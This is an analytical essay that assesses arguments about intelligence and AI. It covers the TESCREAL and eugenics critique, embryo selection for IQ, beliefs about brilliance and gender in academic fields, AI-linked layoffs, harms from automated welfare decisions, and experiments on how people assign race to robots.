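The Butterflies are a hundred times worse than the Geniuses at inventing, but nearly all of them end up with the invention. This counts against the idea that great brains built civilization. It counts less against Amodei, who imagines a *country* of geniuses. If Geniuses had ten friends each, 99.9% of them would have the invention too, and a company can copy what one AI system has learned into all the others. The model also assumes that a Butterfly could make the invention, but some proofs may be too hard for any Butterfly.

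### Is intelligence good for a species?

In August 2026 David Klotz, a researcher in Stuttgart, questioned the value of general intelligence more radically. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* he judges it as a biologist might judge a shell or teeth, by how long the species that have it survive. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*.

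Klotz treats mass extinctions as natural experiments. When an asteroid hit the Earth 66 million years ago, about three-quarters of all species died out. The survivors tended to be small animals that ate many kinds of food and could burrow or live in water, and palaeontologists do not list brains among the traits that helped. He also cites two studies that seem to conflict, one showing that birds with relatively large brains die at lower rates, and the other that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction because their pregnancies are long and their litters small. A big brain may therefore help an individual animal survive even if it makes the species more likely to die out.

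He claims that general intelligence is the only survival strategy that endangers the species using it. It enabled humans to build nuclear weapons, a kind of danger that species such as horseshoe crabs have never created for themselves. He therefore concludes that even a well-aligned AGI would be dangerous, because nobody can fully predict the effects of such powerful abilities.

It is unfair to compare humans with horseshoe crabs, which are a group of species rather than a single one. The horseshoe crabs of 450 million years ago belonged to different species from today's. It would be fairer to compare the group with primates, which have lasted for tens of millions of years. It is also unclear whether only clever species endanger themselves. Cyanobacteria, which Klotz counts as a success, released oxygen into the air, which probably poisoned many other microbes and may have helped to freeze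 most of the planet.

Klotz says the most compelling objection is that intelligence could also prevent an extinction. He answers that no intelligent species has yet done so. That is true, but in 2022 NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it, which less intelligent species such as horseshoe crabs cannot do.

Klotz concludes only that the value of general intelligence is unproven, and even this matters less to the hope in more intelligence than he suggests. He says the practical case for AGI is a claim about survival, but most people who want AI to cure diseases are thinking of the patients. A cure for arthritis would be worth having even if it did nothing to help the species survive longer.

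### AI and the mastery of nature

Cave also thinks that people who expect AI to fix the climate are repeating the project of European colonizers, who treated science and technology as tools for conquering wild land. The philosophers Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno argued in the 1940s that the wish to dominate nature was itself destructive. If they were right, a more intelligent tool for dominating nature seems ill-suited to fixing climate change. Cave also suspects that the promise of a technical solution weakens people's will to consume less, a problem economists call moral hazard.

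A German experiment published in 2016 tested for moral hazard with another technical solution. People who had read about cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere bought more carbon offsets than people who had not, perhaps because the idea alarmed them. The result may not apply to AI, which sounds less alarming, but Cave gives no evidence of his own for moral hazard.

To show that AI already harms the climate, he cites a 2019 estimate that training a single model produced 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Researchers with access to Google's records later found that the estimate was about 88 times too high. Data centres have since grown so much that this correction does not show the industry to be harmless to the climate.

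### Gebru and Torres on eugenics

Cave asks how the history of the concept of intelligence affects people's hopes for AI. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (*First Monday*, 2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the stronger accusation that the framework behind much of the drive for AGI is "rooted in" the eugenics of twentieth-century Britain and America.

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven sets of ideas that Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres think belong together. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* goes through their evidence for including each one.

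| Name | Central idea | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds | Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and order should expand without limit | Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both became known for warning about AI, took part |
| Singularitarianism | AI that improves itself will soon transform the world | Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, and the investor Peter Thiel gave it more than $1.6 million |
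| Cosmism | Minds descended from ours should spread through the universe | Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularize the term "AGI", wrote a manifesto for it |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | Yudkowsky started the movement's main forum, LessWrong |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do as much good as they can | Open Philanthropy, a funder in the movement, gave OpenAI $30 million |
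| Longtermism | The far future matters enormously | Its supporters give a very high priority to preventing extinction, including by AI |

Gebru and Torres make claims about this bundle's ancestry, the attitudes of the people in it, and the harm that the pursuit of AGI does now. A reader could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

### Ancestry

The best evidence that transhumanism descends from eugenics is the career of the biologist Julian Huxley. He named transhumanism in a 1957 essay, where he wrote that the human species could "transcend itself", and two years later he became president of the British Eugenics Society. Transhumanists later helped start and fund AGI research. The founders of DeepMind won Peter Thiel's investment after attending a 2010 conference on the Singularity. Most of the $704 million that Anthropic raised in its first year came from people whom Gebru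 and Torres connect with the TESCREAL bundle of ideologies, including $500 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies.

These links are real, but the wish to build a machine as capable as a person is older than most of them. Computer scientists proposed a workshop on artificial intelligence in 1955, and in 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Their ambitions did not depend on Huxley's ideas. The philosopher Seth Lazar has complained that the TESCREAL story ignores many other strands in the history of AI. The story explains who funded some of the AGI companies better than why people wanted AGI.

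The charge also fits some of the seven movements badly. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord started organized effective altruism, and its first concern was global poverty. In *Against TESCREALISM*, a blogger from that movement denies that it came out of eugenics, and admits to not knowing what roughly half of the seven are.

Eugenicists wanted to influence who has children, and building a machine doesn't do that. Gebru and Torres would answer that the people in the race for AGI share the eugenicists' ideal of creating a superior being, even though their method is different. That may be a fair description of some transhumanists, but it seems less fair to a programmer who wants a tool that can write software and read X-rays.

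Gebru and Torres grant that not everyone who works on AGI holds these views, and Globaia adds that many researchers have never heard of them. Companies without such ties have also joined the race, including DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of an investment fund and whose stated aim is AGI. Money and national rivalry are now reason enough to pursue AGI, though the early transhumanist investors may well have brought the race forward by some years. Even if it were proven that the pursuit of AGI descends from eugenics, concluding from this that building AGI is wrong would be the genetic fallacy.

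### Attitudes

The claim about attitudes doesn't depend on intellectual ancestry, because people can hold eugenic views wherever their ideas came from. Some of the evidence comes from the Extropians' mailing list, where members discussed the intelligence of different races in 1996. Bostrom, then in his early twenties, wrote there that he believed Black people were less intelligent than White people, and used a racial slur. He apologized in 2023 and repudiated the message. Carla Cremer, a former member of the effective altruism movement, described an internal system for rating people that subtracted points for an IQ of 100 and added points only for an IQ above 120.

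*Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of 'Race Science'*, an article in Scientific American, describes a more recent case. Thiel and another investor, David Sacks, praised a forthcoming book by Richard Hanania, who had earlier written for white supremacist websites under a false name. Their praise for the book doesn't show that they shared the opinions he had published under that name.

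This evidence concerns particular people, most of them prominent, so it can't show how common such attitudes are. In the effective altruists' own surveys, more than 70% of those who answered placed themselves on the left or centre-left. They could still have too much respect for IQ, but the old eugenicists' politics are unlikely to have much support in the movement.

The seven groups also disagree with one another. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, notes that Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays it is responsible for deaths. Brennan accepts that the label refers to something real, because both men assume that AI will largely decide the future and that minds like ours are nothing special. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to assume that everyone who holds one of these beliefs holds all of them. Many effective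 altruists worry about AI but have no interest in becoming posthuman.

Transhumanists are politically divided. In the interview *Left Transhumanism*, a member of a transhumanist party describes arguing with its libertarian leaders over whether rich people should be able to fly to an island for unregulated treatments. James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh belong to the movement's left wing. They have called the attack on TESCREAL a conspiracy theory that lumps together conflicting philosophies, and in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025) they discussed what a less "bourgeois" futurism might look like.

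Hughes and Sennesh are too harsh when they call Gebru and Torres's account a "conspiracy theory." Gebru and Torres describe friendships and donations that the people involved never hid, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky did belong to several of these groups at once. Hughes and Sennesh are more convincing when they say that the groups contradict one another. If transhumanists can be socialists or libertarians, knowing that someone is a transhumanist tells you little about whether they would accept a ranking of human beings.

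### Present harm

The third claim is that pursuing AGI hurts people now. Part of the argument, according to the abstract reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, is that nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. An engineer can test a bridge because she knows what it has to carry. Gebru and Torres would prefer companies to build systems with a definite purpose. One of their examples of a system without one is Galactica, which Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarize scientific papers and solve mathematical problems, among other tasks. Meta withdrew the public version after three days because users had got it to produce convincing nonsense.

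This argument is good, but it proves less than they want. Schools and employers rely on people whose abilities no one has fully tested. Developers can at least test a general system for particular dangers, such as helping someone make a weapon, though they will probably miss some.

The rest of the evidence concerns workers and data. In 2023 *Time* reported that workers in Kenya earned as little as $1.32 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could filter them out. The same year, a researcher found child abuse material in a collection of five billion images that developers had used to train image generators, and its publishers then took it offline. These harms would be just as bad if Huxley had never written about transhumanism, and a company with no interest in AGI could have caused them.

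Gebru and Torres also think that talk of extinction draws attention away from such harms. Silva (2026) tested a similar claim in *Whose Safety?*, using language models to sort the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. The share of papers about AI safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, only eight mentioned race, and none made it a central topic.

Silva's method partly guarantees this result, because it put each paper into a single category and defined ethics as the category for harms such as discrimination. A paper mainly about racial bias would therefore nearly always count as ethics, even if its writers thought of it as safety. Another of Silva's findings avoids this problem. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, 55% appeared at three ethics conferences, which published only 2.5% of all the papers. The other 114 or so were among more than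 67,000 papers at the main technical conferences, or about one in 600. Technical AI research as a whole neglected race, so worry about extinction can hardly be the only cause.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) treats the ideas that critics call TESCREAL as part of one particular conception of AI safety, which has its own view of what AGI means for human history. Somebody could reject that conception and still want AI to be safe, much as people who disagree about what justice requires can all be in favour of it.

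Torres has also called for an end to economic growth and to all attempts to "subjugate and control" nature, which goes well beyond Cave's doubts about mastering it. Brennan replies that for most of history only about half of all children lived to 15, and 96% do today. Premature babies in intensive care depend on people controlling nature.

### Choosing embryos for intelligence

The charge of eugenics is easier to understand when the subject is children. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Bostrom published *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, which estimated how much couples could raise their children's IQ by choosing among embryos. Couples who use in vitro fertilization often have several embryos, and a laboratory can read the DNA of each one and calculate a genetic score, like the scores for years of education.

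The arithmetic is fairly simple.

1. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so their variance is 15 × 15 = 225.
2. Suppose a genetic score could capture half of that variance, about 112.
3. Only about half of this variation occurs among the children of the same parents, which leaves about 56. The square root of 56 is about 7.5, so the embryos' predicted IQs have a standard deviation of 7.5 points.
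4. The best of ten embryos will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above their mean. Choosing it gains 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points.

Shulman and Bostrom's figures correspond to a score this good, which nobody had in 2014. The last two columns below show the same calculation for scores that capture less.

| Embryos | Score captures 50% of the variance | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 1.9 | 1.3 |
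| 5 | 8.7 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 8.4 | 5.9 |

Selecting from ten times as many embryos brings much less than ten times the gain, so Shulman and Bostrom also considered a more drastic method. Scientists would grow eggs and sperm from the cells of a chosen embryo, combine them into new embryos and select again. They thought ten rounds of this might add up to 130 IQ points. That estimate is hard to interpret because it is so far outside anything psychologists have measured.

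Companies now sell the simple version. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that Nucleus Genomics charged about $6,000 and Herasight up to $50,000 for services that include predictions of IQ. The geneticist Shai Carmi told the newspaper that current scores capture 5 to 10% of the differences in cognitive ability, and that picking the best of ten embryos might add three or four IQ points. That gain is close to the last column of the table. Many couples have fewer than ten embryos to choose from, and the one they choose may not result in a birth.

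An average gain is also a poor guide to any one child's outcome. In 2019 Carmi and his colleagues calculated genetic scores for height in 28 large families whose children had grown up. Height is much easier to predict than IQ, but the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven of the families. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics said in 2024 that clinics should not yet offer scores of this kind for embryos, and the American Society for Reproductive Medicine came to a similar conclusion in 2025.

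Some people want smarter children for the sake of AI safety. The *Wall Street Journal* described a mathematician, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent years working on how to keep AI from destroying humanity and came to think that smarter people were one of the best hopes. The timing makes this a poor plan, because a child conceived in 2026 won't be ready to do research until about 2050.

Defenders of embryo selection usually say that the evil of the old eugenics was coercion. Virginia sterilized Carrie Buck against her will, with the Supreme Court's approval, whereas a couple who pay for a genetic score can ignore it. This difference is important, but it separates such couples less clearly from Galton. The form of eugenics he called most merciful favoured strains he considered superior, and much of it would have needed no force. Galton differed from these couples more in his aim, because he wanted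 to improve a population and they want to do well by their own child.

Private choices can still put pressure on other people. If most of the parents at a school have selected their embryos, the rest may feel that they are failing their children. Part of the benefit would also cancel out. If every child gained four IQ points, testers would rescale the average to 100, and no child would have a better chance of getting into a good university, though they might all understand their lessons a little better.

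Parents can choose an embryo for its predicted intelligence without believing that less intelligent people deserve less. Parents who pay for a mathematics tutor want their daughter to be good at mathematics, but few of them think that children who are bad at it should have fewer rights.

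## Intelligence as the mark of a profession: who enters the field and whose jobs are counted

People who prize intelligence can make a profession harder for some groups to enter, even if they don't want to deny anybody's rights. Cave thinks this is happening in AI. He also thinks commentators worry about the wrong people's jobs. Researchers can check both ideas against surveys, experiments and employment figures.

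### Brilliance and doctorates

Cave's main evidence about who enters a field is a 2015 study by the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie, the psychologist Andrei Cimpian and two colleagues. They surveyed more than 1,800 academics in 30 disciplines at American universities. Each person rated how much success in their discipline depends on a talent that cannot be taught, and how much it depends on hard work. The researchers then compared each discipline's average ratings with the share of its American doctorates that went to women.

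Disciplines that put more weight on brilliance had fewer women, with a correlation of about −0.6. The pattern held in the humanities and social sciences as well as the natural sciences. Philosophy and psychology both study the mind, for example, but philosophers put far more weight on brilliance than psychologists do. In 2020 women earned 27% of American doctorates in philosophy and 72% of those in psychology.

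African Americans also earned a smaller share of doctorates in the disciplines that prize brilliance. Asian Americans did not, which fits the proposed explanation, because Americans don't usually stereotype them as lacking intellectual talent. According to *What Does It Take to Succeed Here?*, a review of this research, these gaps depend on people both believing that success takes brilliance and associating brilliance with White men more than with other groups.

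The maths that a discipline requires could also explain the pattern. Ginther and Kahn (2015), in *Comment on “Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines”*, looked at scores on the GRE, an entrance test for American graduate schools. Across 28 disciplines, the average maths score of people hoping to study a subject correlated at −0.79 with women's share of its doctorates. They then used regression, which estimates how much one factor matters when the others stay the same. Once they included the maths score, the verbal score and the ratio of the two, beliefs about brilliance no longer made a significant difference.

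In *Response to Comment on “Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions”*, Cimpian and Leslie objected to the ratio because it can be calculated from the maths and verbal scores, so a regression can hardly separate the effects of the three. Statisticians measure this problem with the variance inflation factor, 1 ÷ (1 − R²), where R² is the share of a variable's variation that the other variables predict. They usually become cautious above 10, when the others predict 90% of it. The maths score and the ratio both had factors above 3,000, which means that the other variables predicted more than 99.9% of the variation in each. The resulting estimates were strange. In one model, raising the ratio by one standard deviation was estimated to lower women's share by 17 standard deviations.

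The table shows how the estimated effect of beliefs about brilliance changes with the choice of model. A figure of −0.51 means that when a discipline's emphasis on brilliance is one standard deviation higher, women's share is about half a standard deviation lower.

| Test scores in the model | All disciplines count equally | Disciplines with more respondents count more |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.51 | −0.55 |
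| Maths and verbal | −0.38 | −0.32 (not significant) |
| Maths, verbal and their ratio | −0.16 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |

The middle row is the fairest comparison, because it controls for maths without the distortion that the ratio causes. The effect of beliefs is smaller there but doesn't disappear. Whether it is statistically significant depends on the weights. Cimpian and Leslie had good reason to reject the weights in the last column, since a discipline's number of respondents was unrelated to how precisely the survey had measured its beliefs.

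They also reported that beliefs predicted women's share in all 22 of the other models they tried. Every model used the same 28 disciplines, so this agreement is weaker evidence than 22 independent results would be. When they added only the maths score, it was a stronger predictor (−0.63) than beliefs were (−0.37).

Cimpian and Leslie suggest that the belief that maths takes a gift may itself affect maths scores, if it puts girls off the subject. Ginther and Kahn partly agree. They think stereotypes matter, but mainly those held by parents and by teachers of young children. If so, university departments that stopped talking about genius would be acting too late to change much.

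### Later tests, and computer science

In *Field-Specific Ability Beliefs as an Explanation for Gender Differences*, Hannak, Joseph and colleagues (2023) followed more than 86,000 academics through their public career records. Women were underrepresented among those entering disciplines that prize brilliance and overrepresented among those leaving them. Prejudice against women in those disciplines explained part of the difference.

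This is better evidence than data from a single point in time, because it shows who moves where. But it isn't an independent test of the original survey, because Hannak and colleagues, who include Cimpian, took their measures of both brilliance and prejudice from that survey. They also applied its answers, which came from American academics, to careers all over the world, some of which began decades before it.

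Lin Bian, Leslie and Cimpian reported in 2017 that children learn to associate brilliance with men by six or seven. The researchers read children a description of a "really, really smart" person and asked them which of two men and two women in photographs it described. At five, boys and girls mostly chose someone of their own sex. At six, 65% of boys still did, but only 48% of girls.

That experiment had only 16 boys and 16 girls at each age. Li and Bates (2025), in *Boys are smart (and really dull and pretty average)*, tried it with 737 children in China and Britain and did not find the stereotype. In their Chinese sample, 64% of girls and 67% of boys chose someone of their own sex as the brilliant person. Most children of both sexes chose a man when asked to pick out a very slow-minded person. The children's answers about brilliance also did not predict which careers interested them, although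 boys and girls had quite different interests.

The Chinese children were about ten, but a later sample of English children was close in age to Bian's oldest group and saw the same photographs, so the failure is hard to dismiss. It weakens the claim that young children learn the stereotype and choose careers accordingly, but leaves open whether adults hold the stereotype and whether departments act on it.

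None of these studies treats AI separately from computer science, and evidence from computer science can't settle the dispute about maths. Computer scientists prize brilliance more than academics in many other disciplines do, and applicants to the field have unusually high maths scores relative to their verbal scores, so both explanations predict few women. Philosophy is more informative because its applicants average 153 in maths and 160 in verbal reasoning, yet few women take doctorates in it.

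Experiments that Bian and colleagues published in 2018 come closest to testing Cave's prediction. Women became less interested in jobs and internships when the descriptions asked for brilliance instead of dedication, so a company that advertises for geniuses may well be losing applicants. But nobody seems to have tested Cave's suggestion that famous AI researchers' public praise of intelligence has the same effect.

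He also cites the low share of women in technical jobs, which was about one in five at Google and Microsoft in 2019. Women were earning about a fifth of American computer science degrees at the time, so much of the gap probably arose before hiring.

### Bonuses in a meritocracy

Cave argues that a community that believes it rewards only talent may become more biased, because its members stop checking themselves. He cites as evidence *The Paradox of Meritocracy in Organizations* (Castilla and Benard, 2010). In three experiments, 445 people, most of them business students with work experience, played managers at an invented company and divided $1,000 in bonuses among three employees. Two employees, Michael and Patricia, had equally good reviews, and the third had a weaker one.

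Before deciding, some participants read company values that stressed fairness and pay for performance, while the others read values that did not. The table shows who got the larger average bonus.

| Experiment | Participants | Values stressing merit | Other values |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 229 | Michael, by $46 | Patricia, by $51 |
| Second | 115 | Michael, by $34 | Patricia, by $47 |
| Third | 101 | Michael, by $46 | Patricia, by $2 |

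In the first experiment, Patricia's bonus was about 11% smaller than Michael's when the company stressed merit. Female participants favoured him as well.

The bonuses in the last column may reflect the wording of the other values, which in the first two experiments told managers to use their own discretion. Castilla and Benard suspected that this had made participants worry about bias in the reviews and pay Patricia extra to make up for it. When they removed the references to discretion for the third experiment, her advantage disappeared.

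The third experiment is therefore the best test of the effect of talk of merit alone. Michael still came out $46 ahead under the values that stressed merit, but the difference between the two groups of participants was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.16). With only 101 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The evidence is suggestive but weaker than Cave's summary implies.

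The experiment also concerns performance more than intelligence. The company promised to reward good work, and one of the reviews praised the employee as hardworking. An experiment on merit isn't evidence about brilliance, though Silicon Valley may prize both. The same problem affects Cave's example of a 2017 memo in which a Google employee argued that women were less suited to coding. By Cave's account, the memo said that women thought less systematically and were more neurotic, and neuroticism is not a lack of intelligence.

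### Lawyers, designers and call centres

Cave begins his argument about jobs with books and articles that predicted trouble for professionals, such as a 2019 *Forbes* article on whether AI would put lawyers out of business. He reasons that if people regard intelligence as what qualifies someone for a profession, they will expect intelligent machines to take over the professions. But he thinks people who are already marginalized are much more likely to suffer.

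This was a natural expectation in 2020, because robots and ordinary software had mostly replaced routine work. But in November 2019 Mark Muro and colleagues at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, had already found evidence against it by comparing the wording of AI patents with job descriptions. Workers with bachelor's degrees were more than five times as exposed to AI as workers who had only finished high school.

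Studies of newer AI systems found a similar pattern. In 2023 the Pew Research Center estimated that 27% of American workers with a bachelor's degree were in the most exposed jobs, compared with 12% of those with only a high school diploma. By race, the figures were 24% for Asian workers, 20% for White, 15% for Black and 13% for Hispanic workers. Women were more exposed than men, at 21% against 17%. In 2025 the International Labour Organization found a wider gap between the sexes in rich countries, where women do most of the clerical work.

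Exposure means only that AI could do or help with many of a job's tasks. A radiologist whose software finds tumours may read more scans and keep her job. Layoffs are more direct evidence of job losses to AI, though the reasons employers give for them are not always reliable.

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The economists saw AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, but did not list lawyers. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that an October memo from the bank also described effects in finance, telecoms and administrative services.

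The monthly figures vary widely. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced job cuts in May 2026, by another firm's count, and for only 1,265 in October. Some employers may have meant that they needed the wages to pay for AI, not that AI could do the work. Goldman still expects a wave of layoffs later (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*), and forecasts that companies will probably wait for a recession to make most of them (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*).

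Young people are having trouble starting careers, and unemployment is now higher among young technology workers than among technology workers in general. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, describes a Stanford study that found an employment shortfall of about 19% among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Among people who have lost a job, however, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that those aged 35 and over are suffering most.

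Meanwhile, Goldman estimates that construction linked to data centres has added 319,000 jobs beyond the normal trend since 2022, though these jobs end when the buildings are finished.

Cave's claim has so far been a poor prediction of who would lose work to AI. Most of the affected occupations are white-collar, and they include programming, a profession especially proud of its intelligence. If commentators expected "intelligent" machines to take educated workers' jobs merely because of the word, they had a poor reason for a belief that turned out to be roughly right. Since it was roughly right, the history of the concept of intelligence isn't needed to explain why they paid attention to these workers.

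Customer service is the exception that supports Cave's argument. Most American customer service representatives are women, Black workers hold a larger share of these jobs than of all jobs, and the pay is low. Losing the job may also hurt a representative with no savings more than it would hurt a lawyer, so counting jobs does not measure harm.

The count of layoffs also leaves people out, because it covers only cuts that a company announced and blamed on AI. It misses unfilled vacancies, and it would usually miss a freelance illustrator who stops getting commissions or a call centre in Manila that loses an American contract. These gaps could hide much of the damage to poorer workers, but nobody can tell how much from Goldman's figures.

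### Decisions by software

Cave supports his claim about marginalized people with four books, by Ruha Benjamin, Virginia Eubanks, Safiya Noble and Cathy O'Neil. His phrase "most affected by AI" covers both harm from automated decisions and the loss of work to machines. The books are mostly about what happens when software sorts, scores or describes people, and they offer much less evidence about who loses work.

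Eubanks describes how Indiana automated its welfare system starting in 2006. Over three years the state denied more than a million applications for benefits, 54% more than in the previous three years, often because the applicant had made a small paperwork mistake. The change hardly affected well-off people, because they don't apply for food stamps.

In a 2016 study, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a crime-forecasting program on records of drug arrests in Oakland, California. The program would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although surveys suggested that both groups used drugs at similar rates. Its predictions were misleading because they were based on where police had made arrests, not on where people used drugs.

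The evidence on credit is more mixed. Robert Bartlett and colleagues found that US lenders, including online ones, charged Black and Hispanic borrowers more for mortgages than comparable White borrowers. Online lenders overcharged by less than other lenders on mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration, but by about the same amount on mortgages backed by the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. A biased program can still be an improvement on the people it replaces, so critics need to compare the two.

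Cave was largely right about who is at risk from automated decisions. It is less clear whether an obsession with intelligence made people overlook them. Poor people's troubles with welfare offices got little attention long before the offices were automated, and journalists may overlook benefit claimants because they know fewer of them than lawyers.

The same person can also suffer both kinds of harm. Someone who loses a job to AI may have to claim unemployment benefits through an automated system. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used one to detect fraud in unemployment claims. The state later reviewed more than 22,000 fraud accusations that the system had made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong.

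## Race in images of AI: the evidence and its interpretations

The software that turned people down for benefits in Indiana had no face. When film-makers, newspapers and robot companies give AI a face, it is usually a pale one. Cave and Dihal, in *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), trace this to the old habit of ranking people by intelligence. They think White people in the English-speaking West have claimed intelligence as their own for so long that they imagine an intelligent machine as White too. (With a capital, "White" is the ethnic category, and "white" is the colour.)

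This can only be right if people see machines as having a race in the first place.

### Asking people what race a robot is

A robot has no ancestry, so it can't have a race the way a person does. Its features may still lead people to assign it one, which Cave and Dihal call racialization. In *Robots and racism*, Bartneck, Yogeeswaran and colleagues (2018) recoloured pictures of Nao, a small humanoid robot, to match the skin of White and Black people in photographs. They then asked people to pick the robot's race from a list. According to Cave and Dihal, 53% to 70% picked the race that matched the robot's colour, depending on the experiment, and 7% to 20% picked "does not apply".

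Giving people a list of races encourages them to choose one. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who worked on the experiments, later made the modest claim in *Do robots have race?* that people are willing to identify a robot's race "when asked". They didn't need much prompting, however. In a separate sample with no other task, only 11.3% chose "does not apply" for the dark robot and 7.5% for the light one, according to The Next Web (2018).

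In *Robots Can Be More Than Black And White*, Addison, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2019) found that participants agreed less about the race of a dark robot than that of a light one. About 65% called the light robot White, but only 47% called the dark one Black, and 21% thought it was Latino. In a different group that also saw a brown robot, 28% called the dark one Black.

These robots all had human skin colours. Most real robots are closer to plain white, and Built In's *Do Robots Have a Race?* pointed out that the 2018 experiments left open whether people see race in a plain white or plain black machine. Jessica Barfield's *Discrimination and Stereotypical Responses to Robots as a Function of Robot Colorization* addressed this more directly by asking 175 people how society would treat robots of eight colours. They expected more discrimination against a black or rainbow-coloured robot than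 against a white one. A robot's colour therefore affects how people expect it to be treated, but the rainbow result suggests that this may not always be because they see race in it. Barfield also asked about society's attitudes, which may differ from the participants' own.

### The shooting game

Bartneck and colleagues also wanted to know whether a robot's apparent race changes how people treat it. They borrowed a game psychologists devised in 2002 to study police shootings. A man appears on screen, holding either a gun or something harmless such as a wallet, and the player has a fraction of a second to shoot or hold fire. Players tend to shoot armed Black men faster than armed White men, and to decide faster not to shoot unarmed White men than unarmed Black men, a pattern psychologists call shooter bias.

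Bartneck and colleagues mixed pictures of men with pictures of the recoloured Nao, and found shooter bias towards both. Ogunyale, Bryant and Howard (2018), in *Does Removing Stereotype Priming Remove Bias?*, objected that the players had rated Black and White Americans just before the game, so they were probably already thinking about race. When they left out such prompts in their own study of 198 people, the robot's skin colour made no significant difference to how people saw it.

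Addison and colleagues answered this objection by taking the human targets out of the game and moving the question about race to the end. Their 106 players still took slightly longer to spare an unarmed dark robot than an unarmed light one. They shot armed robots of both colours equally fast and made no more mistakes with one colour than with the other.

The researchers then added a brown robot and two other models, and tested 312 new players. This time they found no significant shooter bias overall. The table gives the average time, in milliseconds, that players took to decide not to shoot an unarmed robot.

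| Robot | Dark | Brown | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nao, two colours, first half of the game | 638 | – | 633 |
| Nao, two colours, second half | 627 | – | 619 |
| Nao, three colours | 612 | 613 | 615 |
| InMoov, three colours | 600 | 595 | 600 |
| Robosapien, three colours | 595 | 583 | 586 |

Addison and colleagues suspect that the greater variety of robots removed the bias. Alternatively, the addition of a brown robot may have led fewer players to see the dark one as Black, so any prejudice against Black people would have affected their responses less. Some bias remained, since players were still slower to spare the dark Robosapien.

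Cave and Dihal cite this paper as evidence that shooter bias extends to robots. But the sentence they quote from it describes the 2018 experiment, and they don't mention that the bias disappeared when the researchers added another colour.

### Insults and job assignments

Strait, Sánchez Ramos and colleagues (2018), in *Robots Racialized in the Likeness of Marginalized Social Identities*, collected YouTube comments on three very lifelike female androids. They counted a comment as dehumanizing if it was sexualizing, racist or abusive. This was true of 42% of comments on Bina48, which looks Black, 36% of those on Yangyang, which looks Asian, and 18% of those on Nadine, which looks White. (Cave and Dihal say that both of the others got more than twice as many as the White one. For Yangyang it was slightly less than twice.)

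The study used only one android of each race, so any other difference between them could explain the result. Bina48, for example, is just a head and shoulders. Strait and colleagues also looked at comments on three famous women. Dehumanizing comments made up 11% of those on Beyoncé Knowles, who is Black, 13% of those on Cameron Diaz, and 17% of those on the Chinese model Liu Wen. Beyoncé's fans may account for her lower figure, but it is not what one would expect if race alone explained the comments on the androids.

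In the largest study, *From Human Bias to Robot Choice*, He, Zhang and Barfield (2025) showed 421 Americans four workplaces with nobody in them and asked which of six robots they would send there. The robots differed only in colour. Four had skin tones, one was silver and one was teal.

| Workplace | Light | Medium | Brown | Dark | Silver or teal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 27.9% | 15.0% | 7.6% | 4.3% | 45.1% |
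| Home tutoring | 23.5% | 9.3% | 5.5% | 6.7% | 55.1% |
| Construction site | 8.8% | 7.8% | 11.9% | 19.0% | 52.5% |
| Sports field | 8.1% | 8.1% | 15.2% | 20.0% | 48.7% |

In about half of the choices, participants avoided skin tones. The other choices followed American stereotypes about who does which job. But White participants were less likely than any other group to choose the light robot for the hospital (17.1%, compared with 37.9% of Asian participants), perhaps because they were worried about looking prejudiced.

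In a second experiment, with 617 people, each scene included a human worker. Some of the workers fitted a stereotype, such as a Latino builder or a Black athlete, and others did not. The odds that people picked a robot of the worker's colour were nearly six times as high when the worker fitted the stereotype. That ratio probably overstates the influence of the pictures, because even in the first experiment, which showed no workers, people chose the stereotyped colours about 17% of the time and the other colours about 8%.

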